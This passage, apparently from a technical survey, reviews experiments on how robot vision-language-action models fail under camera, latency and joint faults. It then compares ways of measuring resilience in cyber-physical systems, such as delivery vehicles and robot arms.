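In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (September 2026), Suh, Han and colleagues used such interventions to study camera faults in two models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. A simulated arm carried out household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The researchers either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the moment the fault began, while the other camera kept working. They also trained a version of each model without proprioception.

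The table gives task success when the fault lasted from the start of the attempt. Each figure covers 450 attempts.

| Model | Normal | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with joint readings | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GR00T with joint readings | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0% |
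| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |

Faults in the wrist camera did more damage than faults in the scene camera, and a frozen image was never better than a black one. Joint readings helped considerably when the image was black but much less when it was frozen.

This ranking depends on when the fault begins. In one set of tests, with 150 attempts per fault, the researchers introduced the fault only after the gripper had closed. When π0.5 received joint readings, it succeeded in 77.3% of attempts with a black wrist-camera image, 69.3% with a frozen wrist-camera image, and only 6.7% with a frozen scene-camera image.

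Another test suggests this happens because the model depends on different cameras at different stages of a task. The researchers paired a current image from one camera with an image from ten frames earlier from the other, and checked which of the two the model's movements matched. Early in a task, the movements matched the wrist image in 77% of cases. While the arm was carrying an object, they matched the scene image in 61.5%.

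### Similar success, different harm

Suh and colleagues also recorded what the arm did to its surroundings. These are the results for π0.5 with joint readings when the wrist camera failed at the start, again with 150 attempts per condition:

| Measure | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Attempts that moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
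| Share of time in contact with something other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Attempts with a force above 100 N for at least five time steps (0.25 s) | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Attempts in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Both faults would look severe in a test that counted only successes, but the test would not show that one of them makes the arm far more dangerous to anything nearby.

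The success rates of 21.3% and 0% are not very similar, but the version without joint readings gives a closer match. It succeeded in 0% of attempts with a black wrist camera and 0.7% with a frozen one, yet sustained high force occurred in 2% and 30%, respectively. Failed attempts also last longer, which leaves more time for collisions. But even within the first 105 time steps of the attempts in the table, the arm moved other objects in 2.0% of attempts with a black image and 23.3% with a frozen one.

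The force figures are harder to interpret because the simulator recorded the largest contact force anywhere on the robot, including between its own parts, but not which parts or objects were touching. Some of the 36% may therefore come from the arm pressing against itself.

When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, models without joint readings dropped the object more often with a black image than with a frozen one. π0.5 dropped it in 28.7% of attempts with a black image and 6.7% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 42.7% and 6.7%. With joint readings, both models dropped few objects, and the difference between the faults was too small to be reliable.

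The same test on a real arm, which had to put a block in a bowl, used ten trials per condition. When π0.5 received joint readings, it succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with a black image from the scene camera and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial when the wrist camera had either fault. Without joint readings, it also failed every trial when the scene camera had either fault.

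In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have, which never happened with normal images. Ten trials are enough to show that the wrist camera is important, but nine successes versus five is only weak evidence that one scene fault is more harmful than the other. If the two were equally harmful, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven. The simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits with frozen images, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

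### Why an old image can be worse than none

Suppose the delivery vehicle's arm reaches down for a parcel, and in each time step the model lowers the hand by a tenth of the distance shown in the wrist image. Starting at 20 cm, the hand moves 2 cm, then 1.8 cm, then 1.62 cm, slowing as it approaches. If the image freezes at 20 cm, every step is 2 cm, so the hand reaches the parcel after ten steps, or half a second at 20 steps per second, and keeps pushing. A black image, unlike a frozen one, does not show a wrong distance, but the network still produces some movement.

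The simulated arm behaved similarly, with its error growing as the frozen wrist image became more outdated. Suh and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between the arm's movements and those in a normal run, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. For π0.5 with joint readings, the median cosine was 1.00 during the first 20 steps and −0.10 between steps 50 and 79.

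The researchers also tried to repair the fault by replacing the network's encoding of a frozen image with the average encoding of many normal images, which contains no information about the present scene. Successes rose from 9 to 102 of 150 attempts for the scene camera and from 0 to 39 for the wrist camera. Since removing the old information helped, it must have been harmful.

An old image can still be useful if the view has changed little since it was taken. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so once the gripper holds an object, an image from a second ago still shows the object in roughly the right place. When the wrist camera froze around the time of the grasp, replacing the frozen image in the same way reduced success from 103 to 71 of 150 attempts.

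### What each input contributes

Suh and colleagues tested which information the models needed by making selected things invisible to one camera while leaving them physically in place. When they hid all objects from the wrist camera, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for GR00T, with or without joint readings, although the scene camera still showed every object. When they instead hid the whole robot from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts with joint readings and 13.3% without. Joint readings can partly replace a picture of the arm, but they don't show where the bowl is.

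*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. Its harshest test added errors of 5 cm and 8° to the reported position and orientation of the hand. The first movement of π0.5 changed no more than it normally does between runs. The first movement of another model, X-VLA, changed 23 times as much, because it commands absolute hand positions and needs the hand's current position.

But the cameras were working in that test. Perhaps π0.5 makes little use of joint readings until an image is missing, much as fusion in the delivery vehicle depends on the radar mainly in fog. Differences in training could also explain the results, since Suh and colleagues trained their own versions. If the first explanation is right, a test that corrupts one input while the others work can miss a dependence that matters when another input fails.

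Models also differ in how much they depend on the wrist camera. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut off cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks and marked the images as missing. They counted only scenes that the model could solve with all cameras working. When the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 retained about 6% of its usual successes, compared with 24% when both outside cameras failed. The older GR00T N1.5 retained about 16% in either case.

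### Repairs and their side effects

Developers can train a model to cope with missing images. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera in 20% of the training examples for π0.5. Blacking out the scene camera during training raised success from 22% to 94% when that camera's image was black, and from 2.7% to 53% when it was frozen. Doing the same with the wrist camera raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% with a black wrist image and from 0% to 30% with a frozen one. The protection did not carry over to the other camera, and the model trained with scene-camera blackouts succeeded only 14.3% of the time when the wrist image was black.

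To locate the change, the researchers copied one part at a time from the scene-trained model into the original. When the scene camera's image was black, the original succeeded in 22.7% of attempts. Success rose to 38.0% with the copied image encoder and 26.0% with the copied action expert. It rose to 90.0% with the copied vision-language part, which combines the images, instruction and joint readings. Most of the improvement therefore came from this part, though the experiment does not show which of its weights were responsible.

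An engineer who uses total attention weights as a shortcut for such an analysis could badly misjudge dependence. These weights determine how strongly the network draws on each piece of its input. The trained model gave more attention to the working camera, but adjusting the original model to match the trained model's division of attention between joint readings and cameras raised success only from 22.0% to 26.7%.

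Some repairs raised success but also increased unwanted contact. Replacing the encoding of a black scene image with the average encoding raised the success of π0.5 from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts in which other objects moved rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. Without joint readings, wrist training raised success with a black wrist image from 0% to 56%, but unwanted contact rose from 0.4% to 3.5% of the time. Part of that increase is unavoidable because the arm has to go near other objects to do its job. Unwanted contact normally occurred 2.3% of the time. With a frozen wrist image, the same training raised contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of the time without improving success.

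Telling the network that an image is old has not yet worked well. The researchers added an input that marked each camera's image as current or old. When the wrist camera froze, the robot succeeded in 10% of attempts with this input and 2% without it, but each figure came from only 50 attempts, so the difference could be chance.

### Late answers

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of a large network's calculation time by adding delays to simulated tasks with moving targets. In one task, π0.5 had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. A delay of 100 ms reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a bowl moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets hardly moved, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points.

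The difference follows partly from how old the image is when the arm acts on it. If the arm carries out *H* movements per chunk and the calculation takes *L* time steps, the average age is

(*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps.

With *H* = 5 and steps of 50 ms, this is 2 steps (100 ms) without delay and 4 steps (200 ms) with a 100 ms delay. The plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms, and the bowl has to land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre.

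Delays also make the arm pause if it waits for each new chunk, which makes it harder to keep up with a moving target. When π0.5 had to drop an object into a moving basket with a 200 ms delay, it succeeded 48.5% of the time with pauses and 81.5% of the time when the arm continued with the previous chunk during the calculation. The average age of the images was the same in both cases, so the pauses explain most of the loss.

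Two other studies found that old images worsen performance. In *RAVEL* (2026), a model for moving objects succeeded in 46.9% of attempts when its images were two steps old and 31.1% when they were eight steps old. In *Homeward* (2026), unmodified models lost 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on information 0.25 s old without correcting for the delay. The arm had already left the position shown in the image, so the new chunk of actions repeated movements the arm had just made.

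In a counterexample from *vla.cpp* (2026), GR00T N1.7 still succeeded in nine or ten of ten attempts with added delays of up to 2 s. Ten attempts are enough to detect only large effects, but the result is plausible for a task in which nothing moves while the robot waits. The acceptable delay therefore depends on the task and speed.

### Stuck joints and corrupted memory

Even when a model chooses the right movement, a faulty arm can fail to make it. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a simulated seven-joint arm with one joint locked at a time. The average success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 96.6% to 48.4%, ranging from 0% to 86.9% depending on which joint was locked. Because a locked joint makes some tasks physically impossible, the paper also tests increased joint friction, which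 leaves every position within reach. At the highest friction level, average success was still only 55.1%.

Errors accumulated in the closed loop, so the longer a joint stayed locked, the less often the model finished the task after the researchers released the joint. A conventional controller that was given the identity of the locked joint and adjusted each movement accordingly did not improve the average success rate (46.8%). A small additional network that inferred the fault from recent joint movements and corrected the commands raised the rate to 55.2%. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, the model failed every trial without the correction and succeeded in most trials with it.

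*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar correction layer that compares each joint's commanded and actual motion. The layer raised the success rate from 24.8% to 59.3% when the fault was in a joint that had never been faulty in training. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) instead gives the model a health value for each joint, so another part of the robot must diagnose the fault.

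Small errors in the commands themselves can be just as serious. In *RobustVLA* (2025), random noise of 2.5% of the maximum command reduced the success rate of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, to 52.4%, and noise of 5% reduced it to zero. Methods that protected models against image noise gave little protection against other kinds.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 300 random bit changes in memory were harmless, while a handful of selected ones reduced the success rate to zero. The openpilot experiments showed the same pattern.

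### Compensation and containment

Joint training lets a network use one input to make up for another without engineers writing a rule for each combination of faults. For example, readings from the arm's joints partly replaced a picture of the arm, and training with black images greatly extended this ability. A modular design could do the same, but its developers would have to define the messages between modules and decide in advance how fusion should use them.

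However, the compensation is not automatic. The scene camera still showed the objects the researchers had hidden from the wrist camera, but the models could not use its view. Two inputs that contain the same information can back each other up only if the network has learned to switch between them. Compensation can also hide a fault. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* cites evidence that joint readings can dominate vision, so that a robot keeps making the movements of a task even though the images show that it has failed.

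The main drawback of a single network is that engineers have fewer places to check for an error or contain it. In the modular delivery vehicle, the fusion module could reject an old camera message before it reached the planner, but in a single network the old image starts mixing with the other inputs in the first layers. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually deploy these models without any explicit check on how well the robot is doing its task.

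Suh and colleagues tried to contain the fault by blocking all use of the frozen scene camera's data within the network. This raised the success rate from 1.3% to 47.3% in the published version of π0.5, but lowered it from 25.3% to 18.0% in a version they had trained with joint readings. Engineers would therefore have to retest such a barrier after every retraining.

Engineers can still check what enters and leaves the network. The software that replaced frozen images, for example, detected them by comparing each image with the previous one, since a live camera rarely produces two identical images. Neither this check nor checks on speed and force at the output depend on the network's internal structure. But these checks cannot detect that the network has received a good image and overlooked the parcel in it. With a readable object list, engineers could at least compare the list with data from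 another sensor.

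## What resilience means and how it is measured

Two robot arms can fail at the same task but do very different amounts of damage. To compare such systems, engineers have to decide what counts as acceptable service and how quickly a system must regain it.

Resilience is the ability to keep acceptable service under disruption, or to regain it in time. Other definitions differ slightly. Dacier quotes Jean-Claude Laprie, a co-author of the standard vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, who defined it as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes." For Laprie these changes could be functional, environmental or technological, so they include a new type of traffic signal as well as a broken sensor. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* also counts adjustments made before a disturbance as resilience, such as slowing down when fog is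 forecast. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the word to mean the largest disturbance a system can take while still meeting its specification, which is closer to robustness.

A claim of resilience is clear only if it names the service, the disruption and the time allowed. For example, a delivery vehicle that breaks down for three hours may still deliver every parcel the same day, but not every parcel within the hour.

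### Reliability, robustness, fault tolerance and safety

A system can have any of these four properties without being resilient, and can be resilient without having them.

| Property | Has it, but is not resilient | Is resilient, but lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: correct service without interruption for a stated time | The vehicle breaks down once in five years, but then spends a month in the workshop | The camera program crashes every hour, but the vehicle slows down, restarts it and is back at full speed in 10 s |
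| Robustness: acceptable service over a range of outside conditions | The vehicle keeps its lane in winds up to 80 km/h, but cannot find the lane again after a stronger gust | Ordinary gusts push the vehicle over the line, but it returns within a second |
| Fault tolerance: no service failure despite faulty components | A second computer takes over if the first fails, but a closed road leaves the vehicle stuck all day | The vehicle stops when its only computer crashes, but drives on after a 20 s restart |
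| Safety: no unacceptable harm to people or surroundings | The vehicle parks in a lay-by at the first doubt and waits there until someone collects it | The vehicle knocks over a cyclist, then completes its deliveries on schedule |

The cyclist example works only if "acceptable service" means punctual deliveries. If it also means injuring nobody, the vehicle is not resilient.

### Lost performance

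The most common measures start from a graph of performance over time. Many engineers call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", because performance is what the graph usually shows. One measure, described in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the expected one:

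*R* = ∫ actual performance d*t* / ∫ expected performance d*t*.

If performance means speed, the area is the distance travelled. Suppose a fault makes the delivery vehicle drive at 5 m/s instead of 15 m/s for 40 of 100 seconds. It covers 60 × 15 + 40 × 5 = 1,100 m instead of 1,500 m, so *R* is 73%.

Very different disruptions can give the same result:

| Behaviour during the 100 s | Distance | *R* | Time below 10 m/s |
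|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s for 40 s | 1,100 m | 73% | 40 s |
| Standing still for 26.7 s | 1,100 m | 73% | 26.7 s |
| 11 m/s throughout | 1,100 m | 73% | 0 s |

*RESMETRIC* (2025) describes this weakness and suggests also measuring the time spent below a threshold, as in the last column. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which studies disruptions on metro lines, sorts existing measures into four groups: magnitude, duration, area and rate. In the first row of the table, the vehicle loses up to 10 m/s (magnitude) for 40 s (duration) and so travels 400 m less (area). The rate would be how quickly it sped up again.

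To calculate *R*, an engineer needs a performance quantity, an expected curve and a time interval. The interval has a large effect, and the same 400 m loss gives an *R* of 97% when the interval is 1,000 s instead of 100 s. One curve describes only one event, and *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) notes that some researchers therefore collect curves for many kinds of disruption.

A performance curve may also look normal while a system is losing its ability to recover. Suppose a gust pushes the vehicle sideways. The vehicle halves its deviation every 0.3 s with new steering, but every 3 s with worn steering. It returns to its lane and arrives on time in both cases, but with worn steering it is closer to instability. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed warning signs on this slower return, called critical slowing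 down. In simulations of standard robotic systems, the signs appeared well before instability.

### Recovery within a deadline

A requirement such as "the vehicle is always in its lane" treats a half-second departure as a complete failure. In *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead set two time limits. The system must meet its requirement again within α seconds (recoverability) and then keep meeting it for at least β seconds (durability). They write this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time:

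*R*(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ.

Here φ is the requirement, ¬φ means it does not hold, U means "until" and G means "always". The requirement may fail at first, but within α seconds it must start to hold and then keep holding for β seconds.

The score is a pair of numbers that show by how much the system meets or misses each time limit. Suppose a vehicle must return to its lane within α = 3 s and stay there for at least β = 10 s. A vehicle that returns after 2 s and stays for 15 s scores (1, 5). One that returns after 5 s and stays for 40 s scores (−2, 30). Chen and colleagues rank the first vehicle higher because it meets both limits. They leave (2, 5) and (3, 3) unranked because the first is better on durability and the second on recovery. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses such scores to choose between control strategies.

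The formula counts only the first return. If the vehicle comes back after 1 s, drifts out again half a second later and returns for good after 2.5 s, it fails the durability limit. The same behavior would satisfy a looser formula that required only some lasting recovery within 3 s.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that delivered packages to two rooftops. The drone had to stay at least 1.5 m from buildings, but its load made it spiral as it climbed, and it repeatedly came closer than that. With both limits set to 4 s, its slowest recovery took 4.25 s. The score measures how long a violation lasts but not how bad it is, so it would have been the same if the drone had scraped along the wall during those seconds.

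The end of a recording can also distort the result. The drone never exceeded its 120 m height limit, yet its worst durability score for that limit was −4 s. The score was negative because the calculation includes the last instant of the flight, when no time remains to stay below the limit.

To use the method, an engineer needs a recorded or simulated signal, a requirement that is either true or false at each moment, and the two time limits. The logic does not determine what those limits should be.

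### An actuator that works against the controller

A broken actuator may keep acting on a system after the controller has lost control of it. The International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes after thrusters on its Nauka module malfunctioned, as Bouvier and Ornik recount in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022). They call a system resilient to such a malfunction if it can still reach every target, whatever the uncontrolled actuators do.

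The system may be much slower, however. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, therefore compare the shortest time to a target before the malfunction, *T*_N, with the shortest time afterwards, *T*_M. They assume that the lost actuators do whatever delays the system most, while the controller can measure their actions and respond. Quantitative resilience is the worst ratio over all targets:

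*r* = min *T*_N/*T*_M.

Suppose two motors move a cart along a rail, and its speed is the sum of their contributions. One contributes up to 1 m/s in either direction and the other up to 0.5 m/s, so together they can move the cart at 1.5 m/s. If the weaker motor goes out of control and pushes the wrong way, the cart's top speed falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 m/s. It then needs 6 s instead of 2 s to reach a target 3 m away, so *r* is one third. If the weaker motor had stopped working instead, the cart could still travel at 1 m/s and *r* would be two thirds. If the motors were equally strong, one pushing the wrong way could hold the cart in place, and the system would not be resilient.

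The exact calculation applies to driftless systems, which stand still when their actuators do nothing. The delivery vehicle is not driftless because it keeps rolling. For linear systems in general, *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) gives only bounds on *r*. The original method also required each actuator to be equally strong in both directions (*Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, 2021), which rules out brakes.

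To compute the ratio, engineers need the equations of motion, the limits of every actuator and a list of the actuators that are out of control. The ratio does not cover perception faults. It depends only on arrival time, so it does not account for collisions along the way or the energy used. A spacecraft might reach its target after a malfunction but use most of its fuel. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) therefore measures the additional control energy instead of the additional time.

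### How much degradation a system can take

Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, measure resilience by finding which combinations of degradation a system can have while still meeting all its requirements, rather than by following a particular disruption. They call the set of these combinations the resilience capacity and use its volume as the score.

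Suppose the delivery vehicle must be able to stop within 36 m. Its brakes can lose a fraction *x* of their strength, and its reaction can take up to *y* = 1 s longer than usual. The requirement is

7.5 + 15*y* + 22.5/(1 − *x*) ≤ 36.

The vehicle can tolerate a 20% loss of braking (a stopping distance of 35.6 m) or an extra delay of 0.2 s (33 m), but not both (38.6 m). On a square plot of braking loss (*x*) against extra delay (*y*), the acceptable combinations cover about 4.5% of the area.

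The percentage depends on the range of degradation considered, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the vehicle's resilience is poor. If the engineers considered only delays of up to 0.5 s, the same vehicle would score 9%. The volume also gives every combination of degradations the same weight, although slightly worn brakes are much more common than brakes that have lost 90% of their strength. The shape of the region is more useful than its volume because it shows which degradations the vehicle can tolerate together.

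With many kinds of degradation, engineers cannot check every combination. Matei and Zhenirovskyy studied a simulated production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of parts. For each combination of machine degradations they tested, a program checked whether the line could still meet weekly demand. They used the results to train a classifier to predict the outcome for other combinations, and chose each new test by picking a combination the classifier was least certain about. They also assumed that if the line could meet demand under one set of degradations, it could do so under any milder set, which gave them more training examples without more tests.

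The classifier was right for 82% of the test cases after 1,281 checks and 90% after 2,561. A simpler sampling method reached 50% and 71%. Half of the test cases were acceptable, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Most of the errors may be the dangerous kind, in which a classifier labels an unacceptable case acceptable. The published tables give different numbers of acceptable cases for the same test set, probably because the true and predicted labels are swapped. If so, about 16% of the cases that the better classifier labelled acceptable were unacceptable. The check itself is also optimistic, because it lets machines divide their time between part types in ways that a real schedule may not allow.

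The method requires a simulation, a complete list of requirements and a list of known degradations. It can help forecast when wear will make a system fail its requirements, but it can't account for unlisted kinds of degradation. The assumption that milder degradation is always safer is also doubtful for a vehicle with monitors. A timer raises the alarm if the camera network stops, but the planner may keep using the network's reports when they are only slightly out of date.

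### Essential parts, performance and mitigation

For robots under cyberattack, Giaretta (2026), in *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks*, replaces a single score with three yes-or-no questions:

- Are all the devices that the current task or the robot's own protection strictly requires still uncompromised?
- Is the robot's performance still above a set threshold? The threshold is stricter if an attack has compromised a required device.
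- Is there a mitigation, such as isolating a device or giving its role to another, that would make both answers yes?

The robot is resilient if the first two answers are both yes, or if the third is yes. Giaretta's example has eight cameras and four arms, with one camera and one arm marked as required. If attackers disable two spare cameras and a spare arm, the robot can keep operating. If they also disable the required camera, performance may still be high enough, but the robot is resilient only if another camera can take over. If no mitigation exists, the robot must enter a safe state or halt.

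Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, implemented the framework on a simulated service robot with wheels and two arms. The tasks were to drive to a place or to fetch a bottle. They calculated performance from the number of compromised devices:

performance = e^−(*a* × required devices + *b* × other devices).

With *b* = 0.2, losing both arms on a driving task gives e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.72. Restoring one arm raises the score to 0.82, so the robot can continue. The eight scenarios covered the combinations of the three answers:

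| Devices attacked | Required device lost | Performance acceptable | Mitigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, small penalty | No | Yes | Not needed | Finished |
| Both arms, large penalty | No | No | None | Halted |
| Both arms, large penalty | No | No, then yes | Available | Finished |
| Left wheels while fetching | Yes | Yes | None | Halted |
| Wheels, arms and grippers while fetching | Yes, then no | Yes | Available | Finished or halted |
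| Left wheels while driving | Yes | Yes | None | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm | Yes | No | None | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm | Yes, then no | No, then yes | Available | Finished |

In the fifth scenario, the robot finished according to the paper's text but halted according to its summary. For the robot that lost its left wheels while fetching the bottle, the published settings give a score of 0.67, below the threshold of 0.99, so its performance should have counted as unacceptable.

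These tests mainly check whether the software follows the definitions. Imrell and colleagues made detection perfect, and every mitigation removed its attack completely. Engineers applying the framework to a real robot would have to supply a list of required devices, a performance formula, thresholds and a detector of compromised devices. Such a detector looks for attacks, so it would not detect that an uncompromised camera network had missed the man with the ladder.

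The framework also assumes that a mitigation takes effect before the next control cycle. If the delivery vehicle's spare camera takes 2 s to start, the vehicle travels 30 m without a view of the road, yet the framework counts it as resilient. Imrell and colleagues added a delay to their simulation, but the three answers still contain no deadline.

### Measures based on structure

Engineers can also examine a design before they have any performance data. In *Graph Analytics for Cyber-Physical System Resilience Quantification*, Dagnas, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) represented a water-treatment test plant in Singapore as a graph, with components as nodes and their relationships as links. They calculated each node's eigenvector centrality, which is high if a node has many links to nodes that are themselves highly central:

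*x*_v = (1/λ) × (sum of the neighbours' scores),

where λ is a constant that belongs to the graph as a whole. If one computer is linked to four devices, its score is twice that of each device. If a second computer is linked to all four as well, each computer scores only 1.41 times as much as a device, so the design depends less on either one.

Dagnas and colleagues compared the original plant with one that had more sensors and another that also had spare pumps and controllers. The average scores were 3.51, 2.61 and 2.20, respectively. They interpreted the decline as a gain in resilience because the additional components gave the plant more ways to keep working. The method also identified the controllers and pumps as critical points.

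The averages are weaker evidence. Adding components reduces the relative importance of each one, even if the new components are useless in an emergency. A comparison with a plant with the same number of extra but irrelevant parts would have tested this. The published scores also run from exactly 0 to exactly 10, which suggests they were rescaled, so the drop from 3.51 to 2.20 cannot be read as a 37% improvement.

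The method of Dagnas and colleagues needs only a diagram of the components and their links, so it is useful early in a project. However, two computers that run the same faulty program look like independent backups unless the diagram includes the program. Dagnas and colleagues acknowledge that the method also leaves out the time a plant needs to recover.

### Is stopping safe?

Suppose the delivery vehicle loses its camera on a road where other vehicles travel at 30 m/s, and it halts in its lane. A driver behind it takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². To avoid a stationary vehicle, the driver needs

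30 × 1 + 30²/(2 × 5) = 120 m.

If the delivery vehicle instead continued at 15 m/s, the driver would only have to slow by 15 m/s to match its speed, which requires a gap of 15 × 1 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 37.5 m. On a bend with only 100 m of visibility, the driver could easily avoid the moving vehicle but would hit the stationary one at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

Driving on without a camera is also dangerous. Suppose that crawling to the next lay-by carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, while standing in the lane carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute. Stopping is then safer only if someone removes the vehicle within 10 minutes. Which option is safer therefore depends on the road, the remaining sensors and the time until help arrives. In Wuhan, some of the stalled robotaxis stood in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads.

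Imrell and colleagues write that halting prevents further damage. This is plausible in their simulated room, which contained two boxes and two tables, but not on a motorway, where traffic could hit a stopped car, or for a hovering drone, which falls if it switches off its motors.

Engineers should therefore define a safe state in terms of the system's surroundings. For the delivery vehicle, they could require that it leave the traffic lanes within a set time after any fault. The vehicle would then need to keep enough steering, power and perception to reach a lay-by, and engineers would exclude any degradation that leaves it with less than this when they calculate its resilience capacity.

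### Late recovery and harmful success

A system can also recover quickly but too late to prevent harm. Suppose fusion loses a pedestrian who is 50 m ahead and detects them again after 1.5 s. The vehicle is then 27.5 m away but needs 30 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s. Perception still meets a 2 s recovery limit, and over 100 s it works correctly 98.5% of the time.

The limit was wrong for this situation. Engineers can calculate the right deadline by dividing the safety potential at the start of the fault by the speed, which gives about 1.3 s here. A fixed deadline of 2 s would be adequate for a pedestrian 60 m ahead but too long for one 32 m ahead.

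A recovery deadline makes sense only for harm that the system can undo. The vehicle can make up for a late parcel or return to its lane, but it cannot undo a collision. A temporal logic formula can require that the distance to a pedestrian always stay above zero and that, if it falls below a safety margin, the vehicle restore the margin within α seconds.

The opposite problem arises when a robot completes its task but hits things along the way. In the camera-fault experiments, one repair nearly tripled the success rate but doubled the share of attempts in which the arm moved other objects. The next table applies the six measures to all three hard cases.

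| Measure | Halts in fast traffic | Recovers after a collision | Finishes while hitting things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the speed curve | Low score, but the same as for parking in a lay-by | High score if the vehicle soon drives on | Perfect score if speed stays normal |
| Recovery and durability | Notices the danger only if a requirement covers it | Passes unless another requirement forbids collisions | Passes unless another requirement forbids contact |
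| Quantitative resilience | Does not consider traffic | Does not cover perception faults | Considers only arrival time |
| Resilience capacity | Notices the danger only if a requirement covers it | Excludes the fault if a requirement forbids collisions | Excludes the fault if a requirement limits contact |
| Giaretta's framework | Allows halting as a last resort | Resilient if no device is compromised | Resilient if no device is compromised |
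| Eigenvector centrality | No change | No change | No change |

Only the two measures based on requirements that engineers write can handle all three cases, and only if the engineers think of the right requirements. Giaretta includes avoiding collisions among the robot's goals, but the framework checks whether the devices needed for that goal are intact, not whether the robot hits anything.

### Can one number summarise resilience?

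Measuring resilience with a single number makes it easier to compare designs, set a legal minimum or train a controller. This works well when all the designs are equally safe and face the same disruption, because the buyer can choose the one that loses the least performance.

When one design performs better and another is safer, their ranking depends on how performance and safety are weighted. Suppose design A covers 90% of its normal distance during a disruption and scores 0.8 for safety, while design B covers 60% and scores 1. With equal weights, A scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.80. If safety counts for 70%, B scores higher, 0.88 to 0.83. The ranking changes when safety counts for 60%, and measuring the vehicles cannot show which weight is correct. Converting everything into money or expected injuries would also give one number, but somebody would still have to decide how many late parcels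 to treat as equivalent to one injury.

A score that measures only recovery can also omit drawbacks such as higher emissions. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations. New decision-making policies helped the robot recover faster from disruptions such as darkness, with less fluctuation and less human help, but the additional computing raised its carbon dioxide emissions.

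An index can also measure something other than its name suggests. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) calculates "adaptive capacity" as 1 minus the ratio of a controller's mean squared error after recovery to its error before an attack, with negative results set to 0. If the error returns exactly to its pre-attack level, the index is 0, the same as if the controller had never recovered. The paper describes values between 0 and 1 as partial recovery, with an error still larger than before the attack, but the formula gives such values only when the error is smaller than before.

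A better approach is to treat safety as a limit and compare performance only among designs that meet it. The limit has to be a maximum rate of harm under stated disruptions, because no vehicle could meet a limit of zero harm. For the designs that remain, engineers can report the lowest performance, the recovery time and how long the vehicle stays recovered, each with its typical and worst values. As with Chen and colleagues' pairs, some designs cannot be clearly ranked, and the choice between them depends on what the vehicle is for. An ambulance operator may care most about recovery time, while a parcel company may prefer the vehicle that covers the most distance in a day.

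## Contracts between learned and conventional components

Resilience measures describe how a whole system copes with a disruption. To improve or replace a single component, engineers also need a requirement for that component. They can write it as a contract, which states what the component guarantees when its stated assumptions hold. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers check each component against its own contract, then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the environment. If both checks succeed, the whole system is safe under the stated conditions.

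### Contracts for the example vehicle

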